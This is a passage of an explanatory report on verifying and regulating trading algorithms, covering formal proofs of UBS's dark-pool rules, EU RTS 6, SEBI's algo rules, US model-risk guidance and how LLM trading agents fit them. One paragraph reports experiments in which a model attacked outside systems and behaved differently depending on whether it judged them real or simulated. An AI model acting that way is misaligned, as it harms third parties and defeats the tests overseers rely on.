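Ordinary testing would also have found the flaw in UBS's rules if someone had thought to test for transitivity. A firm order and two conditional indications at the same price, with random sizes and arrival times, form a cycle whenever the firm order arrives between the two indications and the later indication is larger. This happens one time in six, so a few dozen random tests would almost certainly have found a cycle.

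A proof is more useful after someone has repaired the rules. Suppose UBS had decided to rank all firm orders above all conditional indications at the same price. A million random tests without a cycle would suggest that the repair worked, but they could miss a rare combination. To prove that it worked, an engineer could write each order as a list of its price, type, size (if it is conditional) and arrival time. The new rules rank two orders by the first entry that differs, as a dictionary ranks two words by the first letter that differs. Dictionary order is transitive, so the repaired ranking is too.

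Proofs about a whole venue are harder because the venue may process any number of orders. In *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)*, Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues (2020) explain that Imandra first checks a repeating process up to a fixed number of steps. Covering every number of steps takes induction, the method used in the proof about the share-selling program. Passmore and colleagues almost always begin with the limited check because models and properties of real systems typically contain mistakes, and this check is a quick way to find them. The number of cases adds to the difficulty. Aesthetic Integration reports that testing a simple exchange's matching rules for one kind of fairness meant analysing more than 400,000 separate regions of possible behaviour.

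### The model and the running code

A proof about a model does not apply to a computer that behaves differently from the model. While UBS's dark pool was accepting sub-penny orders, its Form ATS stated that the pool accepted only orders priced in whole pennies and screened out the rest. Anyone who built a model from those statements could have given a valid proof that no sub-penny order ever entered the book, even though UBS's computers were accepting such orders.

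Someone therefore has to compare the model with the production system. Ignatovich and Passmore suggest using the model to generate tests for the real software, and running the model on past trading data to see where its results differ from the real system's. In its letter, Aesthetic Integration urged the SEC to ask IEX, a venue that had applied to become an exchange, to make this comparison systematically and report every deviation. Such a comparison would probably have exposed UBS's sub-penny orders within days, because they were common. But it covers only the cases that arise in the tests or the data, so part of the evidence about the running system still comes from samples. A firm can also try to prove that its production code is equivalent to the model, which removes this limitation for the code that the proof covers. The firm must still make sure that every server runs that code, which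 Knight failed to do.

The model may also contain mistakes. UBS's filing ranks conditional indications by price, then size, then time. The code in Imandra's notebook leaves out time, although a comment in the code mentions it. The omission doesn't affect the three-order cycle, but it could have affected a proof about some other property.

Other errors occur in parts of the system that nobody has modelled. UBS's sub-penny orders came partly from its router, which a model of the matching rules would not include. FX News Group's *FINRA fines UBS Securities for inaccurate statistics regarding order execution* describes a later case, in which the same dark pool published 41 monthly reports with wrong statistics between 2015 and 2019. A coding error had based the statistics on parent orders instead of the child orders that the pool received. UBS paid $475,000 over the error, which a proof about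 order ranking would not have prevented.

An LLM agent's prompt, like UBS's filing, describes in prose how a system should behave. A prover could find contradictory instructions in a prompt once someone had translated them into logic, and it can check an agent's individual actions against fixed rules. But UBS's engineers could compare their order-matching code with the formal model, or even prove the two equivalent. An agent runs on a network with billions of weights instead, so testing is the practical way to check whether it follows its prompt.

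Even a complete proof would have covered only a venue's matching rules. A venue has fairly clear duties that people can write down as properties, such as handling orders in the sequence it has promised. A trading strategy also has to make good decisions about an uncertain market. The proof that the share-selling program never sells more than 10,000 shares would still hold if the program sold all of them at the day's lowest price.

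### Use in finance since 2015

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from people who build or sell the tools. In 2017 Passmore said that top global investment banks were using Imandra to analyse trading venues, without naming any. In 2020 Passmore and colleagues named Goldman Sachs, the trading-technology firm Itiviti and the trading venue OneChronos as users. Kerber, in *Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software*, lists Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Bridgewater among the industry leaders applying such methods. This evidence does not show how much of these firms' software has been checked with a prover.

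Other groups have worked on the problem independently of Imandra. Sarswat and Singh (2019), in *Formal verification of trading in financial markets*, developed a formal framework for the algorithms that exchanges use to match buyers with sellers. One property they study is that no trader gets a worse price than their limit. *High Assurance Software* (2022) describes Morphir, a system that translates business code from languages used at large investment banks into a common form that provers can analyse. The paper reports only initial experience with Morphir.

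Cost is one likely reason the methods have not spread further. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, by a practitioner who scopes such projects, argues that each client has a break-even point below which a project costs more than it is worth. Sometimes the client does not care about the property the expert wants to prove. Chip makers have a clearer incentive. According to Aesthetic Integration, a faulty division circuit in the Pentium processor cost Intel nearly $500 million in 1994, and its competitor AMD responded by having specialists verify the division design of its next chip before manufacturing it.

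Regulators do not seem to have taken up the proposal to replace prose filings with formal models. In a 2017 talk, Passmore said there was a "pressing need" for venues to describe their matching rules formally to regulators and market participants, and he repeated this almost word for word in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (2024). In the 2017 talk, he also placed venues at the bottom of a stack of financial algorithms, below order routers and trading algorithms, and treated the higher layers as future work.

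In the newest development, LLMs write the formal models. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which an LLM translates Python code into a model and Imandra's prover then analyses it. The case studies include the London Stock Exchange's order-expiry rules and fee schedule. On Imandra's own benchmark of questions about program behaviour, LLMs with the tool scored 41 to 47 percentage points higher than LLMs alone. Building the model from source code avoids the main weakness of the UBS study, which had only a filing to work from, but the LLM may mistranslate the code. To help people catch such errors, the prover divides the model's behaviour into distinct cases and generates an example of each, which they can compare with what the original program does.

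## Europe and India: rules for releasing a trading algorithm

Regulators in the European Union and India have rules about what a firm must do before it lets an algorithm trade. Neither set of rules mentions AI, but both would cover many LLM agents that trade.

### From testing to live trading in the EU

The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6. The European Commission published it in March 2017, and firms have had to comply since January 3, 2018. It covers investment firms whose software determines some feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing.

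In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explained in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) how national regulators should apply these rules. According to the briefing, a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order. Software that only suggests trades to a person is exempt, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. The briefing is not binding, but the Central Bank of Ireland passed it on to firms within two months in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

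Under RTS 6, a broker in the EU must set out how it will develop and test the share-selling program before releasing it. The method must ensure that the program follows the exchange's rules, keeps working when markets are under stress and does not "behave in an unintended manner". This program's intended behaviour is easy to state because the client's order sets a quantity, a volume cap and a price floor. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release.

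The broker then runs a conformance test to check that the program and the exchange's systems interpret each other's messages correctly. Suppose the exchange reports volume in lots of 100 shares. The program would read 42,000 shares as 420 and sell at most 42 shares in the next minute. The program's logic would be correct, and a proof about it would still hold, but the order would take far too long. Firms must repeat the test before every material update and when the exchange materially changes its own systems.

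Tests of the program's behaviour must run in an environment separate from live trading. Knight Capital showed why in 2011, when one of its desks used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes. The broker may build its own test environment or use one from an exchange or a vendor.

The next step is controlled deployment. Before the program goes live, the broker must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission says that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should watch a new algorithm more closely than usual. For example, the broker might start with one stock on one exchange and a maximum of 500 shares a day.

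Every order must also pass automatic checks before it reaches the market. The broker must set limits on price, order value, order size, the number of messages it sends and how many times a strategy can execute without a person stepping in. Once a strategy reaches that last limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This shutdown would have stopped Power Peg, the runaway function in Knight's router.

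While the program trades, staff must watch it in real time, and their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. That would have been a big improvement on Knight's unread e-mails, but unlike an automatic limit, an alert can come after the damage is done. Knight's router was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, so it could have made more than 7,000 in five seconds.

The article on monitoring also shows how much one word can matter in a prose rule. The text that the European Commission adopted in July 2016 assigns monitoring to the trader, the risk management function "or" an independent control function, which a reader could take to mean that any one of them is enough. The later official text has an "and" after the trader, and ESMA reads it as requiring two separate lines of defence.

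RTS 6 requires the broker to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue. The broker must also know which algorithm sent each order, so that it can cancel only the orders of a faulty one. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades. Many of Power Peg's orders filled as soon as they arrived, so cancelling orders would have helped Knight less than shutting down the router. RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

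The broker must assess all its trading algorithms and their controls once a year. The risk management staff write a report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

These rules address most of what went wrong at Knight, but not the mistake that started the accident. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review every material change to the live systems beforehand. Knight's new code could have passed that review, because the technician made that mistake afterwards, when he left one server out of the installation.

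### Hard blocks, soft blocks and child orders

RTS 6 lets each firm choose the values of its limits. In 2022 a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices, hit the Nordic stock markets. In 2024 ESMA and the national regulators examined how firms were using their pre-trade limits. Most firms had built them into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust. Much of the 2026 briefing is a response to these findings.

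Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it or get around it by splitting the order into smaller pieces. Changing the limit requires the risk and compliance staff. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader may dismiss. ESMA recommends that dismissing it take some effort, such as entering the order again.

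The broker might set a soft block at 4,000 shares per order and a hard block at 5,000. In the first section's example, the program's 4,200-share order in minute 1 would then trigger a warning, and its 5,800-share order in minute 3 would never reach the exchange. As written, the program counts every order it sends as sold, so it would stop with 5,800 shares unsold. The block would have worked, but the unsold shares would give the broker another reason to make the program count confirmed sales instead.

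A limit on the size of each order does not catch a program that repeats itself. Three orders of 4,200 shares all pass the hard block of 5,000, but together they sell 12,600 shares for a client who wanted to sell 10,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, which it says is meant to catch loops in the executing algorithm. The third order would fail this check because it would raise the total from 8,400 to 12,600. The SEC criticised Knight for not making this comparison.

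### What counts as a strategy, and as a change

A firm has to test each trading strategy and retest it after a material change, so it needs to know what counts as one strategy. RTS 6 does not define the term. Some firms treated everything they did across many markets as one strategy, while others claimed to have thousands. ESMA now defines a strategy as the decision logic that one or more algorithms follow to pursue a particular trading objective autonomously. It must produce observable trading behaviour, and supervisors must be able to test it and distinguish it from other strategies.

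ESMA uses "strategy" more loosely than Osborne does. Under Osborne's definition, two versions of the share-selling program with caps of 10% and 5% are different strategies, because they sometimes send different orders. ESMA could treat them as one strategy before and after a change, since both pursue the same objective. The looser meaning is convenient for a supervisor, who wants to know which strategy was responsible if a stock's price suddenly drops and would not be helped by a separate name for every possible setting.

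ESMA defines a material change as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. Its briefing lists six types:

| Type of change | ESMA's examples | A case from the share-selling program |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way to determine price, timing or quantity | Lowering the cap to 5% of volume |
| Execution behaviour | New order types, slicing or routing | Splitting each minute's order in two |
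| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Selling a different stock |
| Risk controls | New thresholds, alerts or kill-switch logic | Raising the hard block to 6,000 shares |
| External dependencies | A new outside provider or data feed | Taking volume figures from another supplier |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | None, because the program does not learn |

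The status of this list is a little unclear, because ESMA says firms must test after every material change but introduces the list by saying that good practice would be to consider retesting. The definition is in any case very wide, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out to clients in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that no one has tested. Suppose the broker raises the program's cap from 10% by half a percentage point each month. Each step looks minor, but after ten months the cap is 15%. A firm can guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with last month's version. For the share-selling program, that comparison takes a few seconds because only one number differs.

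### An LLM agent under the European rules

The broker could instead give the same order to an LLM agent, with the instructions in a prompt. Most of the requirements in the following table concern the systems around the agent, so the broker can meet them much as it would for any other program.

| Requirement | Can an LLM agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Conformance testing | Yes for the software that connects the agent to the exchange; tests must show whether the model reads the data correctly |
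| No unintended behaviour | Only outside tests can provide evidence |
| Separate test environment | Yes, but the agent may behave differently there |
| Limits for controlled deployment | Yes, if other software enforces them |
| Stress tests at twice the peak | Yes, by outside tests |
| Hard blocks and cumulative limits | Yes, if other software enforces them |
| Kill function | Yes, if it works without the agent's cooperation |
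| Yearly self-assessment | Yes, but the section on the agent's behaviour rests on outside tests |
| Distinguishable strategy | Yes for a narrow task, unclear for a broad one |
| Retesting after material changes | Unclear which changes count |
| Explainable decisions | Unclear what would count as an explanation |

The lack of a proof matters most for the ban on unintended behaviour. After a thousand simulated days without a failure, the broker can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than about 0.3% of days. To be equally confident that it fails on fewer than one day in 10,000, the broker needs about 30,000 days without a failure, or 11.7 million decisions at one a minute over a trading day of six and a half hours. If the supplier then retrains the model, the broker has to start again, because the results describe the old model.

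A separate test environment is useful only if the algorithm behaves the same way there as in the real market. The share-selling program behaves the same in both when it gets the same data, because nothing in its code depends on where it is running. An LLM agent might notice that prices look artificial or that the date is wrong, and behave differently as a result. In Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos 5, described in the section on Knight, the model stopped attacking outside systems only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous, so its behaviour could depend on whether it thought it was in a simulation.

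Stress tests mostly measure capacity, and a firm can run them on an LLM agent if the model's supplier can provide enough computing power. But a busy server may process requests in batches of a different size, which can affect the model's output, so the agent might make a different choice from identical market data. A stress test that measures only speed would not detect this.

Material changes are a harder problem. With code, an engineer can often show that a change, such as renaming a variable or correcting a comment, doesn't affect the orders and so isn't material. An LLM agent has no such category of safe changes, because even rewording a sentence in the prompt may alter what the agent does. Experiments with pricing agents suggest this happens in practice. A literal reading of ESMA's definition would make every prompt edit a material change.

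The agent's behaviour can also change without anyone editing it. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions and reread them before acting. If the agent writes on Tuesday that large orders moved the price too much, it may trade in smaller pieces on Wednesday. Nobody has changed the prompt or the weights, so nobody approves the change or records its date. The change could be one of the recalibrations that ESMA worries about, or the strategy working as designed. The briefing does not settle this. A firm could avoid the question by clearing the notes every evening.

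A broad task can also make it unclear what the strategy is. An agent told to sell 10,000 shares has a defined objective, but one told to "make good use of this money" might hold shares for a month and then start quoting prices like a market maker. A supervisor would have trouble saying whether that was one strategy or two. A firm could avoid the problem by giving each agent only one job with a defined objective, such as the share sale.

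RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least "a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. From this modest requirement, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. If a general account is enough, the broker can describe what data the agent receives, what instructions the prompt contains, which limits apply and how the agent performed in tests. But if a supervisor asks why the agent sold 3,000 shares at 10:42 instead of waiting, the broker may have only the agent's own written reasons, which can be misleading.

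Under ESMA's guidance, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and needs adequate understanding and control of its design, testing and operation. This is an added difficulty for firms that rent a model from an AI company. A broker can ask for advance notice of new versions and make sure it can stop trading without the supplier's help, but it has no control over the model's design. ESMA allows firms to cover some technical requirements through contracts in which the supplier promises compliance, but the AI company cannot prove how its model will behave either.

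ESMA seems to have a more limited use of AI in mind. Its briefing describes firms that use generative AI or other advanced methods to produce trading signals, and traditional algorithms to turn those signals into orders. ESMA asks firms to set pre-trade limits that account for the full range of possible signals, whether or not the technology producing them is deterministic. In that arrangement, an LLM might decide each minute whether to sell or wait, and the share-selling program would determine how many shares to send. Because the program would still compute the quantity, the proof that total sales stay within 10,000 would hold. The broker would have to test only whether the model chose good moments to sell.

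The EU's AI Act adds little for now. According to ESMA, the act does not treat trading algorithms as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

### White boxes and black boxes in India

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has gone further in asking whether anyone outside the firm can see an algorithm's logic. Its 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, covers algorithms that ordinary investors use through a broker. Some investors write these themselves, and others buy them from companies that SEBI calls algo providers.

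SEBI issued the circular in February 2025 and planned to apply the rules from August. Brokers and vendors asked for more time, and SEBI postponed the start twice. In a second circular, SEBI (2025) set deadlines for registering products and joining test sessions, and barred brokers who missed them from taking on new customers for this kind of trading starting January 5, 2026. The full framework applied to all brokers from April 1, 2026.

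A broker must get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and seek approval for any change. Every order carries an identifier from the exchange. The exchange runs simulation tests on the algorithms, watches how they behave, and has a kill switch that can stop orders from a single algorithm.

SEBI divides the algorithms into white boxes, whose logic is disclosed and can be replicated, and black boxes, whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. A simple white box might buy a stock when its ten-day average price rises above its twenty-day average, and sell when the ten-day average falls below. Anyone who provides a black box must register as a research analyst, a profession that SEBI regulates, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider has to register it as a new algorithm and write a new report.

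It is not always obvious which category a strategy belongs to. In a comment on *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025), an article by the large Indian broker Zerodha, a reader asked about a strategy like the one with the two averages. He was willing to disclose when it bought, but not its rules for taking profits and cutting losses. This is probably a black box under SEBI's definition, because nobody could replicate the trades without knowing when it sells.

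SEBI's approach makes sense for this kind of algorithm. The customer cannot inspect the logic, but the provider knows it and can write it down, and SEBI can hold a registered professional accountable for the report. In its circular, SEBI also asks exchanges to keep investors' strategies secret, for instance through encrypted submissions.

An LLM agent is a black box for a different reason, since its provider doesn't know the logic either. It would still be a black box even if the provider published everything, including the prompt and the weights of an open model, and fixed the arithmetic so that the same inputs always gave the same order. Customers could then replicate every decision, and in one sense the provider would have disclosed the logic. But a SEBI footnote requires the logic of a white box to be "accessible and understandable to users", and users couldn't understand billions of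 weights even with access to them.

The provider can register as a research analyst, but the circular requires a detailed report on the agent without specifying what it should contain. A provider could describe the prompt and the data and include test results, which would be useful to a customer, but it could not describe the rules by which the agent picks its trades.

The duty to register again when the logic changes is also hard to apply. If "logic" means the prompt, the provider could switch to a different model without registering again, even if the new model traded quite differently. If it also includes the model, every update from the supplier requires a new registration and report. The separate duty to get approval for any change seems to cover both cases, so a cautious provider would keep the same version of the model for as long as possible.

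Another obstacle is that providers' strategies must run on the broker's servers, partly so that the broker controls the risks, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A broker could host a model with downloadable weights, but the best-known commercial models run on their owners' computers. The FAQ does not say whether a small program on the broker's server may query such a model each minute for trading decisions. The exchange's ban on market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, would be easy to enforce on an LLM agent by checking each order.

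All of this applies to agents sold to others. An investor who builds an agent for personal or family use needs to register it only if it sends orders faster than a threshold the NSE sets at 10 a second. The agent in the share-selling example sends one a minute. It could manage an investor's whole savings without anyone examining its logic, as long as its orders carried a standard tag and came from a fixed internet address that the broker had approved. The threshold is a sensible way to find high-frequency traders, but it is little help in judging the risk from an agent that makes a few large decisions a day.

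The rules were still changing in late 2026. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the National Stock Exchange had tightened the rules on fixed internet addresses for these investors. SEBI was also preparing guidelines on AI in the capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026). The guidelines were expected to make companies accountable for their AI, require them to disclose its use, and keep people in charge of important decisions, according to Moneycontrol's *SEBI AI Guidelines* (2026). Bulusu's *SEBI chief unveils AI sandbox to drive innovation with regulatory compliance* (2026) reported that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, had announced plans in October for a sandbox where firms could test AI tools for the markets. Such tests would suit LLM agents better than a report on their logic.

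### The American plan to read the code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed a rule called Regulation AT in 2015 and revised it a year later, according to its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). The rule would have let the CFTC obtain trading firms' source code without a subpoena.

The CFTC's commissioners voted three to two in June 2020 to drop the plan, known as Reg AT, and the agency said it would not compel firms to hand over source code and other intellectual property without a subpoena (CFTC, 2020). At the same meeting, they advanced a proposal with three broad principles for exchanges on preventing disruptions from electronic trading, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, a futures industry group.

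An examiner can learn a lot by reading code. One who had read the code for Knight's router before 2012 might have noticed that Power Peg no longer had a working counter. For an LLM agent, the source code would include the prompt, the tools and any fixed limits, so an examiner could check, for instance, whether a hard block applied to every order. But the examiner would need to access and run the model to find out how the agent would trade in a falling market.

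## US bank guidance on model risk, from SR 11-7 to 2026

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, how much a portfolio could lose and which payments look suspicious. An examiner can read a model's code to check that it computes what its author intended, but the author may still have been wrong about borrowers or markets. For 15 years, US bank regulators dealt with this risk through guidance that covered nearly every kind of quantitative model. In April 2026, they replaced it with a version that leaves out LLM agents.

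### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The older guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve developed it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 defined a model as any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was a number. A formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is a clear example. The share-selling program from the first section probably was not a model, because it estimates nothing. If it predicted the next minute's trading volume and sized its orders to match, the part that made the prediction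 would have counted as a model.

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. It arises mainly when a model contains a basic error or when people use a sound model for the wrong job, such as applying a mortgage formula to credit cards. The main safeguard in SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on an early release, and has no influence if managers can ignore their objections.

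Much of this challenge happens during validation, which assesses whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. Validation covers the inputs, the calculation, the outputs and the reports based on them, and it applies to purchased models and to those a bank builds itself. Generally, people who neither built nor use the model validate it. Banks had to review each model at least once a year. Validation has three parts.

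The first is conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine how the developers built the model and what evidence supports their choices. For the default formula, they might ask why it uses income but not savings, or whether the data behind it cover a recession.

Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check that it is used as planned and that changes in customers, products or markets have not made it out of date. If a bank begins lending to students, for example, a formula fitted to homeowners may give inaccurate estimates for them. Staff can also benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with those of other models.

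Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. If the formula gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 200 of them should default. If 320 do, either the formula's estimates were too low or the economy got worse, and the bank has to find out which. A backtest does the same with past data that the developers did not use to build the model.

When a bank could not carry out one of these checks, for instance because it lacked data, the Federal Reserve wanted senior managers to know about the gap and to compensate for it by adjusting the model's output, restricting the model's use or relying on other models as well. It also wanted documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works.

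### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

About a year after SR 11-7, a risk model at JPMorgan showed the kind of error that validation has to look for. In spring 2012, one of the bank's traders became known as the "London Whale" for his enormous positions in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The bank lost about $6.2 billion. *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (Campbell, 2016) explains that JPMorgan oversaw the trading desk with limits on value-at-risk (VaR), which it calculated in a spreadsheet. VaR is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on 5% of days.

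To estimate VaR, the spreadsheet needed to know how much hazard rates moved from one day to the next. A hazard rate measures how likely a borrower is to default in the near future. JPMorgan's own task force described what went wrong in a January 2013 report, which Dear Analyst, a podcast, and the New Statesman both quote. After subtracting the old rate from the new one, the spreadsheet should have divided the difference by the average of the two rates. It divided by their sum instead:

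```
intended:     change = (new - old) / ((new + old) / 2)
spreadsheet:  change = (new - old) / (new + old)
```

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at exactly half its proper size. Here are three days of invented rates:

| Old rate | New rate | Intended change | Spreadsheet's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.2% | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 2.2% | 1.9% | −14.6% | −7.3% |
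| 1.9% | 2.0% | +5.1% | +2.6% |

Volatility is the standard deviation of these changes, a measure of how widely they spread, so halving every change also halves the volatility. Suppose a position loses $10 million for every 1% rise in the hazard rate, and the rate's true daily volatility is 3%. If the changes follow a bell curve, losses exceed 1.645 standard deviations on 5% of days, so the VaR is 1.645 × 3 × $10 million, or about $49 million. The faulty formula gives about $25 million, so a trader with a VaR limit of $49 million could double the position before reaching the limit.

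JPMorgan's real portfolio was more complicated, and the task force concluded only that the error had probably halved the calculated volatility and lowered the VaR. Dear Analyst calls it "the $6.2B Excel error", which overstates its role. The bank lost the money on its trades, and the formula made those trades look safer than they were.

A reviewer who assessed only the method would have approved it, since dividing by the average is a valid way to measure a relative change. To find the mistake, the reviewer had to compare the intended method with the formula in the cell, or work through one case by hand. A rate that goes from 1% to 1.01% has risen by about 1%, but the spreadsheet gives 0.5%. Benchmarking would also have revealed the mistake, because any correct calculation from the same rates would have given twice the volatility.

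Outcomes analysis would have taken longer but required no knowledge of the formula. Losses exceed a correct 5% VaR on 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If the VaR is half what it should be, and gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed it on about 51 days. After 60 days, the bank would expect about 12 such losses instead of three. A backtest on past data would have revealed the problem before the bank relied on the model.

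The New Statesman complained that Excel keeps no record of changes and gives people no way to check how it reached a result. The second complaint seems too harsh, because anyone can click on a cell and read its formula. JPMorgan's error was easy to miss but easy to locate and correct, like the missing counter in Knight's router.

### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC published the same text with its Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management*, and withdrew three other documents, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

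The three parts of validation survive, and so does effective challenge, but most of the rest is looser:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones, with several exclusions |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how often it changes |
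| Who validates | Generally people who did not build the model and don't use it | Rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | No enforceable standards |

A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it has unusually complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation, with closer monitoring or tighter limits.

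The agencies also promised not to criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. Under a footnote, they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. For example, an examiner who learned that a bank had never tested its VaR formula could not criticize the bank just for not following SR 26-2, but could object that it was taking risks it did not understand.

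Under the guidance, software that follows fixed rules is not a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its design or use. The guidance also excludes generative AI, including LLMs, and agentic AI, but still covers older kinds of machine learning. It therefore covers neither the share-selling program, which uses no such theory, nor its LLM counterpart.

The exclusion for fixed rules makes sense as a definition. The share-selling program doesn't depend on a claim about the world that could turn out false, so a bank only has to check whether it works correctly. But a program that follows fixed rules can still be dangerous, as Knight's router was. The guidance also excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". This exclusion would not cover JPMorgan's spreadsheet, because it applied a statistical theory of risk, even though the mistake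 in it was one of simple arithmetic.

### The dispute over leaving out AI agents

The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank should use its existing risk management to decide what controls they need. OCC (2026) said the wider revision was also meant to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, had urged the government to clarify how the existing guidance applied to banks that use AI, and to favor a risk-based approach that was open to innovation. It also wanted regulators' staff to learn more about AI, so that they would drop "ungrounded concerns". The agencies later declared that the guidance did not apply to LLMs.

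Stanley and Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, both defend the decision. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepts that the technology is changing too fast for definitive guidance but argues that banks must still manage its risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) says he thinks examiners can manage for now because they already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

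The critics mostly agree that the old framework suited LLMs poorly. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to LLMs had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, so the agencies were right to stop. But it objects that they offered no replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI, and who challenges it, but the bank no longer knows which answers will satisfy them.

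Some politicians want much stricter oversight. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, citing the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That request concerns supervision in general, not just SR 26-2.

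The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, which might be obsolete in a year. It is a weaker reason to say nothing about LLM agents, since SR 26-2 prescribes very little for any model. The agencies could have written that its general principles also applied to LLM agents and left the methods open. The best argument against doing so is that banks tend to treat even voluntary guidance as binding. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, though regulators had issued it as guidance. Even a few loose sentences about LLM agents could have come to be treated as requirements before anyone knew what good practice looked like.

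In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's note from July 9, still described this request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

In the meantime, Tolomia (2026) reported, citing Reuters, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun discussing AI in every routine examination, particularly its use in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The discussions were mainly fact-finding, and the agencies had not required particular practices. By October, six people familiar with the matter had told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*) that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI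 risks. The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has also recently published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* on November 4, 2026, as Bulletin 2026-54. It gives the agency's examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI in everyday business such as lending, payments and trading. "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The term does not imply that a system is smarter than people, so a program that flags suspicious card payments would count.

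In the framework, the OCC suggests that a bank could tighten its controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It suggests that a bank may rate risk by those consequences, by how much authority it has given the system and by how closely people supervise it, whereas SR 26-2 classifies systems by technology. The OCC compares two systems that SR 26-2 does not cover. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, it says, may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

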